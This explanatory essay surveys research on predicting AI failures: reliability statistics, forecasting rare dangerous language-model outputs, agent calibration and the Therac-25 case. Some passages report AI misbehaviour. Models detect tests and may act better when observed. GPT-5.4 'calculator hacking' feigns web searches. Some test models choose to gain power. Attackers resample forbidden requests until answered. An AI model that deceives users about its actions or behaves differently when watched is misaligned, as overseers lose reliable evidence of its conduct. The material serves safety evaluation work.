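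Failure rates can also vary, however. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, IBM reported failure rates of between 2% and 5% a month in its AI clusters. An operator who planned for 2% could face two and a half times as many repairs as expected. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a finding that the failure rate in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs can vary sevenfold over time. If a cluster averaged 50 independent failures a week, the weekly count would nearly always fall between about 30 and 70. Unless the counts were very small, a sevenfold change therefore suggests that the failures shared a cause, such as a faulty batch of parts or a change in how people were using the machines.

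### Why software has a failure rate

A program can have a failure rate even though an input that makes it fail once will generally make it fail the same way every time. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, explain that the randomness comes from the inputs. Each fault affects certain inputs, and its failure rate is how often users supply one of them.

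A program's failure rate depends on its users as well as its faults. Suppose a program that prints address labels cuts off any surname longer than 20 letters. A company that prints 500 labels an hour, and has one customer in 10,000 with such a surname, will print a bad label every 20 hours on average. A company whose customers have shorter surnames might never print one, even though it runs the same program with the same fault.

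Bishop and Bloomfield used this idea to put a limit on a program's future failure rate without knowing the rate of any of its faults. Suppose programmers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of remaining after t hours of use, so its average contribution to the program's failure rate is then λe^(−λt). The table shows this contribution for three possible faults after 1,000 hours.

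| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Average contribution (failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.0000005 |
| Every 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.00037 |
| Every 100,000 hours | 99% | 0.00001 |

After 1,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours has almost certainly been found, and one that causes a failure every 100,000 hours adds little to the failure rate. A fault between these extremes contributes the most. The expected contribution of a fault, λe^(−λt), has the derivative e^(−λt)(1 − λt) with respect to λ, which is zero when λ = 1/t. The maximum expected contribution is therefore 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so N faults can contribute at most N/(et) on average. A program that starts with 10 faults will have an expected failure rate of at most 10/(2.718 × 1,000) = 0.0037 failures an hour after 1,000 hours, or about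 one every 272 hours.

N must count all the faults the program started with, including those since fixed. Suppose a program starts with a single fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average, and the fault happens to cause no failure in the first 1,000 hours. The program's failure rate is still 0.001 an hour, nearly three times the limit of 0.00037. The limit holds only for the average across all cases, including those in which the fault appeared and somebody fixed it.

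The calculation also relies on users supplying the same mixture of inputs throughout, and on repairs working the first time. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the effect is limited when some of these assumptions are wrong. If programmers need to see three failures before they can diagnose each fault, the limit becomes three times as high. If a repair introduces a new fault, that fault can also be found, and it makes little difference in the long run. A new way of using the program is more serious, because earlier use did not test the inputs that nobody had tried, so t goes back to zero for that part of the program.

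Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of real failure records. The limit held fairly well over the long term, and in one telephone switching system the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the limit required. The system's performance got worse again as the company installed switches at new sites, where customers used them differently. These comparisons make the method look slightly better than it is, because Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the faults already found. A team releasing a new program would have to estimate N, for instance from the number of lines of code.

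It is hard to see how to apply the formula to a language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and it is unclear what would count as one fault among them. Retraining a model to correct one mistake may also change how it handles unrelated requests, whereas Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that fixing one fault does not change the rates of the others.

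### How many tests does a claim need?

Engineers who can't count the faults can run the system many times and count the failures. If the system has a true chance p of failing on each independent trial, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least one time in twenty, called the 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

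A hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1 in 10,000 claim needs about 47,000 trials. A good system can also fail this test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

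For the most dangerous uses of software, the number of trials needed is impractically large. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they took up the subject because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine running continuously, or 342 years for a thousand.

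Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two possible ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the failures that programmers find and fix during testing, but they concluded that this would still require excessive testing. The formula N/(et) has the same problem. A program that starts with 10 faults would need about 420,000 years of use before the limit on its failure rate fell to 10⁻⁹ an hour.

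The other possibility is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and compare their answers. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But two teams may find the same part of the problem difficult and make the same mistake there. To rule that out by experiment, testers would need billions of hours to show that joint failures are that rare. Butler and Finelli therefore argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

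Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that such reliability is often harder to demonstrate than to achieve. A program might well fail less than once in a billion hours without anyone being able to prove it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

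Most AI systems don't have to meet a target of one in a billion, but they have the same problem because so many people use them. If users send a language model a billion requests a day and one in ten million gets a dangerous answer, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. To rule out such a rate before release by counting failures, a developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

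### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each trial. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of responses to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A tester who collects one response to each of 1,000 queries may see 1,000 refusals and learn only that failures are rarer than about 3 in 1,000. Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also show that some of those queries were much more likely than others to produce a failure.

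The method predicts how bad the worst query will be as the number of queries grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Making the set ten times as large has halved the exponent, from −8 to −4. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹. The tester can then expect at least one of 100,000 users to send a query that produces the failure one time in ten, even though none of the 1,000 test queries produced it more than one time in 10,000.

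Jones and colleagues base this pattern on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. This lets them make claims well beyond what the 3/n rule allows, but those claims hold only if the line stays straight where they have no data.

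To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For speed, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence of instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they missed by 1.7 powers of ten (about 50-fold), compared with 2.4 powers of ten (about 250-fold) for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

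An average error of fiftyfold, with 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten, means that the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or about 3,000-fold, if both figures cover the same forecasts. These errors matter less than their size suggests because most of the probabilities were tiny. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion is a thousandfold error, but it would rarely change a decision. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

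Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they collected many full responses to each query and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The researchers also got good results for other behaviour, such as a model choosing to increase its own power, but they tested this only with artificial multiple-choice questions.

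All these deployments were simulated. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and nobody changed their queries in response to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues expect that the line could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That may be true, but they tested it only on sets up to about a thousand times as large as the initial one.

### Forecasts checked against real use

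A year later, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared forecasts with what happened after real releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had with one model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the next model write the reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. The researchers treated the share of bad replies as a forecast, and after the release they measured that share in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

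One reason for using real conversations is that language models can often recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model which conversations were tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from every type of traditional test and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in the test will be lower than in real use, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error.

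The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast that ranked the kinds of misbehaviour correctly would have a high correlation, because some are far more common than others. The researchers also compared their method with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For the release of GPT-5.4, their method was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall.

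The method was more useful when rates had changed. It beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, and it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. Developers probably care most about these cases, because the old rate is already a good forecast when little has changed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between their simulation and ChatGPT's working conditions, and calculate that with a perfect simulation their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They accept that people shouldn't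 rely too heavily on the method while its errors can be this large. Although they made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the actual rates, they had updated the method after the model's release, so this wasn't quite a forecast made in advance.

The 3/n rule still applies to anything too rare to appear in the simulation. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this works only if somebody knows which conversations are risky.

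### Self-driving cars and uneven months

Self-driving cars provide one of the longer public records of AI failures in which the amount of use is also known. Companies that test them in California must report how many miles they drive and every disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, at 224, but it also drove by far the furthest and had the lowest rate, at one disengagement about every 12,000 miles. Zoox had only 58, but that was one about every 1,700 miles, so ranking the two companies by disengagements alone would put them in the wrong order.

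Under the Poisson model, the variance of the monthly counts around their trend should equal their average. Pan and colleagues found that the variance was close to this for Cruise and Zoox, at 1.09 and 1.12 times the average, but was 2.03 times the average for Waymo and 2.99 times for Pony AI. The extra variation could come from changes in the routes or the fleet, or from months in which one problem caused several disengagements, but the analysis can't show which.

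This extra variation makes forecasts less precise. If a company expects 20 disengagements next month, the Poisson model gives a likely range of 11 to 29. With a variance three times as large, the range is 5 to 35. The extra variation also makes progress harder to detect. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, which looked like weak evidence of improvement under the Poisson model. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish this decline from no change. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI, of about 7% and 14% a month, were large enough to remain detectable after the correction.

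A low disengagement rate doesn't prove that a car is safe, because dangerous driving isn't counted if nobody takes over. The count may also include times when a nervous test driver took over though there was no danger. The figures are most useful for tracking one company over time, provided its drivers and routes stay much the same.

### What makes a forecast fail

Forecasting a failure rate means assuming that future conditions will resemble those in which the data were collected, but users often change those conditions. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of out-of-date data by repeating their forecasts with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose modestly, from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but these were still ordinary chats. The researchers warn that their results don't show what would happen if a model gained a major new ability, such as access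 to a tool that earlier users never had. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates also varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time.

A new model can also fail in a way its predecessor never did. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no earlier failure rate could have predicted it. Williams and colleagues later found that their simulation would have revealed it before the release. But the fault was fairly common, and the simulation could have missed a rarer one.

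Forecasts can also go wrong because failures aren't independent. Suppose one agent misses 1% of the errors in a set of accounts, and a second agent checks its work and also misses 1%. If the two miss errors independently, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, 1 in 100 does, because the second agent catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs of agents probably fall in between. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together, and advise against multiplying the agents' failure rates without evidence that their failures are independent.

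Adversaries cause a different problem, because they choose their inputs. A fault that affects one input in a billion has almost no effect on ordinary users, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the model's faults can keep trying. If a forbidden request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working each time, an attacker who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A developer can make this harder by limiting attempts, but a forecast of failures based on how often ordinary users make such requests will be far too low.

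## Can anyone tell in advance which task an AI system will get wrong?

Suppose two agents process invoices for the same company, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. The steady agent always fails on the one invoice in ten that lists prices in two currencies and always succeeds on the rest. A clerk can predict every one of the steady agent's failures by checking for a second currency, but nobody can predict which invoices the erratic agent will get wrong.

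In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, find the share of runs that succeed, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The steady agent scores 1, because its p is always 1 or 0 and (2p − 1)² is 1 either way. A high score means only that results repeat, so an agent that failed every task would also score 1.

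Randomness between runs limits how accurate any forecast made before the agent starts can be. Forecast error is commonly measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The best forecast for the erratic agent is 0.9 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Even someone who knew each task's exact probability of success, p, would have an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on that task. Averaged over the tasks, this equals (1 − C)/4, where C is the consistency score.

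An engineer can therefore estimate the limit on how predictable an agent's individual failures are just by repeating tasks, before anyone builds a predictor. If the consistency score is 0.64, no forecast made before the run can be expected to have a Brier score below 0.09. If the score is 1, a perfect forecast is possible in principle, but the forecaster still has to identify what distinguishes the tasks that fail, such as the currencies they involve.

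### Calibration and discrimination

Both agents succeed on 90% of the invoices, so a forecast of 90% for every invoice is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed share of successes. But this forecast doesn't help a clerk decide which invoices to check. That requires discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank successes above failures.

Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks that succeeded. They measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. This measure, called AUROC, is about 0.5 for random ranking and 1 if successes always rank higher. The clerk can achieve perfect calibration and discrimination for the steady agent by forecasting a 0% chance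 of success for invoices with two currencies and 100% for the rest. No advance forecast can discriminate better than chance for the erratic agent, except by luck.

Confidence can also discriminate perfectly between successes and failures and still be badly calibrated. Suppose an agent gets half its tasks wrong and reports 99% confidence on those it gets right and 95% on those it gets wrong. A manager who took these figures literally would expect about 3 failures in 100 tasks and get 50. Once the manager noticed the pattern, they could catch every failure by reviewing all tasks with confidence below 97%.

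Calibration helps a manager decide whether to use an agent and how many repairs to plan for, while discrimination helps the manager decide which tasks to keep from the agent. The Brier score is a convenient summary because it reflects both, but a better score may not show which of them has improved.

### Agents' ratings of their own work

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, who may want to change a booking or get a refund. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

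The researchers ran every task five times. They turned off random word choice on models with that option, so most differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in calculations and server load. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Many agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a problem. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

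Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved less consistently. It generally rose on τ-bench but hardly changed on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and reports 95% confidence every time, training it to report 60% instead will make it perfectly calibrated without giving it any information about which tasks it got wrong.

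The improvement on τ-bench also started from a low level. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether a user could raise accuracy by accepting only the work an agent was most confident in. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than accepting work at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were also overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, most models' confidence ratings were of some use, though they had not improved much.

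Mistakes in a benchmark can make agents look less predictable than they are. If an agent confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong, its confidence will count as overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all the agents scored better for predictability on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set.

Small changes in the wording of a request also make failures hard to predict. The researchers reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning, for example by adding typing errors and abbreviations. Although the models mostly performed well when the researchers introduced faults such as time-outs into a fifth of their tool calls, some of them became noticeably less accurate when tasks were reworded. This was particularly true on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start an agent on a different web search. A user who has seen an agent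 succeed at a task therefore can't be sure it will succeed when a colleague phrases the request differently.

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics, covering consistency, robustness to changes like these, predictability and safety. They average the first three into an overall reliability score, which improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose steadily. They report safety separately so that rare disasters aren't lost in an average. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

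These results provide little evidence about whether failures can be predicted in advance, because the agents rated their confidence only after finishing, with the whole record of the task available. An agent that has run into three error messages has evidence that nobody had beforehand. Forecasts made before the run would probably be worse at separating successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues used the agents' own confidence ratings because ordinary users can collect them from any commercial model, whereas some alternatives require access to the model's internal calculations.

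The samples are also small. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the 26 τ-bench tasks fails about five, so its discrimination score depends heavily on how it rated those five. Repeating the tasks gives a better estimate for each one but doesn't add new kinds of task. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and that turning off random word choice may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

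Estimating p from only five runs also inflates the consistency score. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score after five runs is 0.2. The erratic invoice agent would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. True consistency is therefore probably even lower than reported.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent of it. An agent with 90% accuracy can't have a true consistency score below 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. The researchers concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. This is fair, because an agent with 60% accuracy can still score anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

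### Predicting success from the task

People are not very good at predicting a language model's mistakes. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. It also cites evidence that people who have used a model before tend to expect too much of it, especially if the model is large and the stakes are high.

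*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes building a separate system to estimate the chance that an AI system will produce a good result. It would use facts about the task, the user and the AI system, and ideally make its estimate before the AI system runs. If a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the paper focuses less on explaining the failure afterwards than on whether anyone could have anticipated it. It argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

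Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example of why someone might accept lower performance. One self-driving system always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. Another performs better on average, but its failures follow no visible pattern. The first car can be safer because its driver can take over at dusk, while the driver of the second never knows when to intervene. However, the first driver has to drive without the system's help at night.

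*PredictaBoard* tests such predictors, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call assessors. They collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 questions on many subjects. They used some of the questions to train assessors to predict from a question's text alone whether a model would answer it correctly, and tested them on others. They combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of statistical classifier, which gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 pairs of model and assessor in all.

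Most of the assessors did about as well as guessing. Only a few did noticeably better, with discrimination scores near 0.7, meaning they ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one about seven times in ten.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set a limit on the error rate and measure the share of questions a model can answer within that limit when an assessor rejects the riskiest ones. They don't judge by the assessor's predictions alone because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. The best pairs of model and assessor did well with a limit of 20%, which was not very demanding because the best model already answered 75% of the questions correctly. The share of questions accepted fell drastically with limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero with stricter limits. The best pair at one limit was not always the best at another.

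The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a different benchmark with 5,761 questions, and the best pairs were different. An assessor may therefore learn patterns, such as a model's weakness on a certain topic, that hold for one set of questions but not for another.

These results set a low bar, because the assessors were deliberately simple baselines. Pacchiardi and colleagues invite others to build better ones, for instance by using a model's internal activity as it reads the question. They also cite more successful work, including a finding that small language models could predict a larger model's results well enough on certain tasks to almost halve its errors. *PredictaBoard* records only one right-or-wrong result for each model on each question, so it can't show how much of the assessors' poor performance comes from randomness in the models, which no assessor could predict, and how much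 from patterns that a better assessor would find.

One possible improvement is to describe what a task demands instead of relying on its wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for abilities such as logical reasoning and kinds of knowledge such as natural science. A language model rates how much of each a task requires. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, the ratings come from GPT-4o and run from 0 to 5.

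Zhou and colleagues then estimate each AI system's level on the same scales. For example, a question about the path of a thrown ball might need level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in natural science. A system at level 3 in quantitative reasoning would probably fail it, even if its level in natural science were much higher. They also rate how hard the answer is to guess, since a system with no relevant ability will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by choosing at random.

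Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor using these ratings works well on new questions, including those from benchmarks it has not seen. The assessors in *PredictaBoard* struggled with unseen benchmarks. A rating such as "needs difficult arithmetic" plausibly carries over to a new benchmark better than a particular choice of words does. The method depends on GPT-4o rating the demands correctly. Because a task's ratings are the same for every attempt, they also can't predict which attempts will fail when an agent's results vary from run to run.

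### Systematic and random errors

How well any outside predictor can do depends on how many of a system's errors are systematic, like the steady agent's, and how many are random, like the erratic agent's. Hägele, Gema and colleagues measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by splitting a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

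If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the erratic agent averages 0.9 on each invoice, 0.1 below a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which makes the total error 0.10, and 90% of that comes from variance. The steady agent always gets the same result on a given invoice, so its variance is zero and all its error comes from bias.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from most of the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

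Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with longer reasoning than usual and those with shorter reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up more of the error in the group with longer reasoning.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but explains it differently. For many questions, a short line of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one can lead to more. The extra variety would then come from the questions, not the models. This objection matters for claims about how AI systems work, but less for predicting failures, because answers vary more with longer reasoning in either case.

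The results for larger models were mixed. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of error in the larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, but Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. In an artificial task, models learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve, and bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

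In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to drawing conclusions about dangerous AI from this measure, because a model with very few errors would count as highly incoherent if its bias were even smaller than its variance. The invoice example supports this objection. When results are either right or wrong and p is the chance of success, the share of error from variance on any one task is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. An agent that improved from a 50% to a 90% chance of success on every task would fail only a fifth as often, but its "incoherence" would rise from 50% to 90%.

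The share of error from variance rose on questions that took more reasoning, which doesn't follow from this arithmetic alone. Models were less accurate on those questions, and if their chance of success had fallen equally on every question, the share of error from variance would have fallen too.

Replying to RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They defended the result about longer tasks as extremely robust, and said that errors did not consistently become less random as models became more capable. Another critic argues in *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

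If the result about longer tasks holds, individual failures will be hardest to predict in the long jobs that companies increasingly want agents to do. But random errors are easier to reduce by repetition than systematic ones. If the erratic agent processes each invoice five times and the company takes the majority result, accuracy rises from 90% to 99.1%, while the steady agent stays at 90%. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, but the bias did not change.

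Repeating a task can also reveal possible mistakes. If the erratic agent processes each invoice twice, the two runs will differ in whether they succeed 18% of the time. If a company sends those invoices to a human and accepts the other 82%, about 1.2% of the accepted invoices will be wrong. Two runs of the steady agent always agree, so repetition doesn't reveal its mistakes. To catch them, the company would need a person to spot the two currencies, or an outside predictor that had learned to spot them.

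This works only if the company can compare the runs before anything takes effect, because agents often can't undo their actions, as Hägele and colleagues point out. For example, an agent can draft a refund five times and then send only the version most of the drafts agree on.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Even a predictor that is very good at telling failures from successes can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks and fails 100 of them. The predictor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms are true.

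This detector would have a discrimination score of at least 0.92, far above the 0.7 of the best assessors in *PredictaBoard*. It would raise so many false alarms because there are 999 successes for every failure. If failures were more common, a much smaller share of its alarms would be false.

| Failures in 100,000 tasks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
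| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The same detector will therefore give mostly true alarms for a developer who tests it on tasks of which 10% fail, and nearly all false alarms for a customer whose tasks fail once in a thousand. For half the alarms to be true with only 100 failures, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of the successes, about a fiftieth as many as before.

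The detector is useful despite its false alarms. Reviewers who check all 5,085 flagged tasks will see 90 of the 100 failures, compared with about five if they check the same number at random. The failure rate among unflagged tasks is about 1 in 9,500, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall.

### When it is worth holding a task back

An alarm is worth acting on if the reviews it triggers cost less than the failures they prevent. Suppose each review costs $3 and always catches a failure if there is one. Reviewing the 5,085 flagged tasks costs $15,255, or about $170 for each of the 90 failures prevented. That is worth paying if a typical failure deletes a customer database, but not if it sends a $20 refund to the wrong customer. Reviewing the other 94,915 tasks as well would cost about $28,000 for each of the ten remaining failures, so it makes sense only if a failure costs more than that.

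A weaker detector is much less useful. One with a discrimination score of about 0.7 might catch half the failures while flagging a quarter of the successes. In the same 100,000 tasks, it would raise 50 true alarms and 24,975 false ones. Preventing each failure would cost about $1,500, half of the roughly $3,000 it would cost to find one through random checks.

An agent can also abstain by handing a task to a human. Abstaining is worthwhile if the chance of failure times the cost of a failure is greater than the cost of handing the task over. If handing over costs $3 and a failure costs $60, the agent should abstain whenever its chance of failure is above 5%. This rule needs good calibration, because an agent that reports a 2% chance of failure when the true chance is 10% will keep tasks it should hand over.

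An agent with good calibration but no discrimination should make the same choice for every task, either handing it over or keeping it. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of getting each invoice wrong, so at these prices it should hand them all over, and the company would do better not to use it. If a failure cost only $20, the agent should keep them all. The steady agent should hand over only the invoices with two currencies, which costs the company $3 on every tenth invoice and prevents every failure. A company needs discrimination to keep most of an agent's work and still avoid most of its failures.

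Reviewers also have to take the alarms seriously. Someone who has opened 56 good invoices in a row may not look closely at the next one, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had learned to work with dozens of alarms always lit. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, assuming that every task the assessor accepts is safe. In the first example, the tasks that nobody reviews still include ten failures.

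A warning must also come early enough to prevent harm. A predictor that uses only the request can stop an agent before it acts. A confidence rating that the agent gives after finishing can still keep a wrong answer from reaching a customer, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder.

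## Can a class of failure be removed without foreseeing its instances?

A company can stop an agent from deleting a folder by never giving it permission to delete. Nobody has to predict which task would have gone wrong, or why. Engineers in other fields have removed whole classes of failure in a similar way, and the history of a radiation machine shows the danger of removing such protections.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

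Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, which treated cancer with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state, and circuits that checked the beam independently of the computer. AECL gave more of this work to software in the Therac-25 and chose not to copy all the interlocks. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

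In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. She had done this many times and was fast, so she made the correction while the software was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The part of the program that set the beam did not detect the change, but another part did and positioned the equipment for electrons, which no longer matched the beam setting. The screen showed "beam ready". Her patient was due 180 rads, and later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The display showed an underdose, so she pressed the key to continue. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks.

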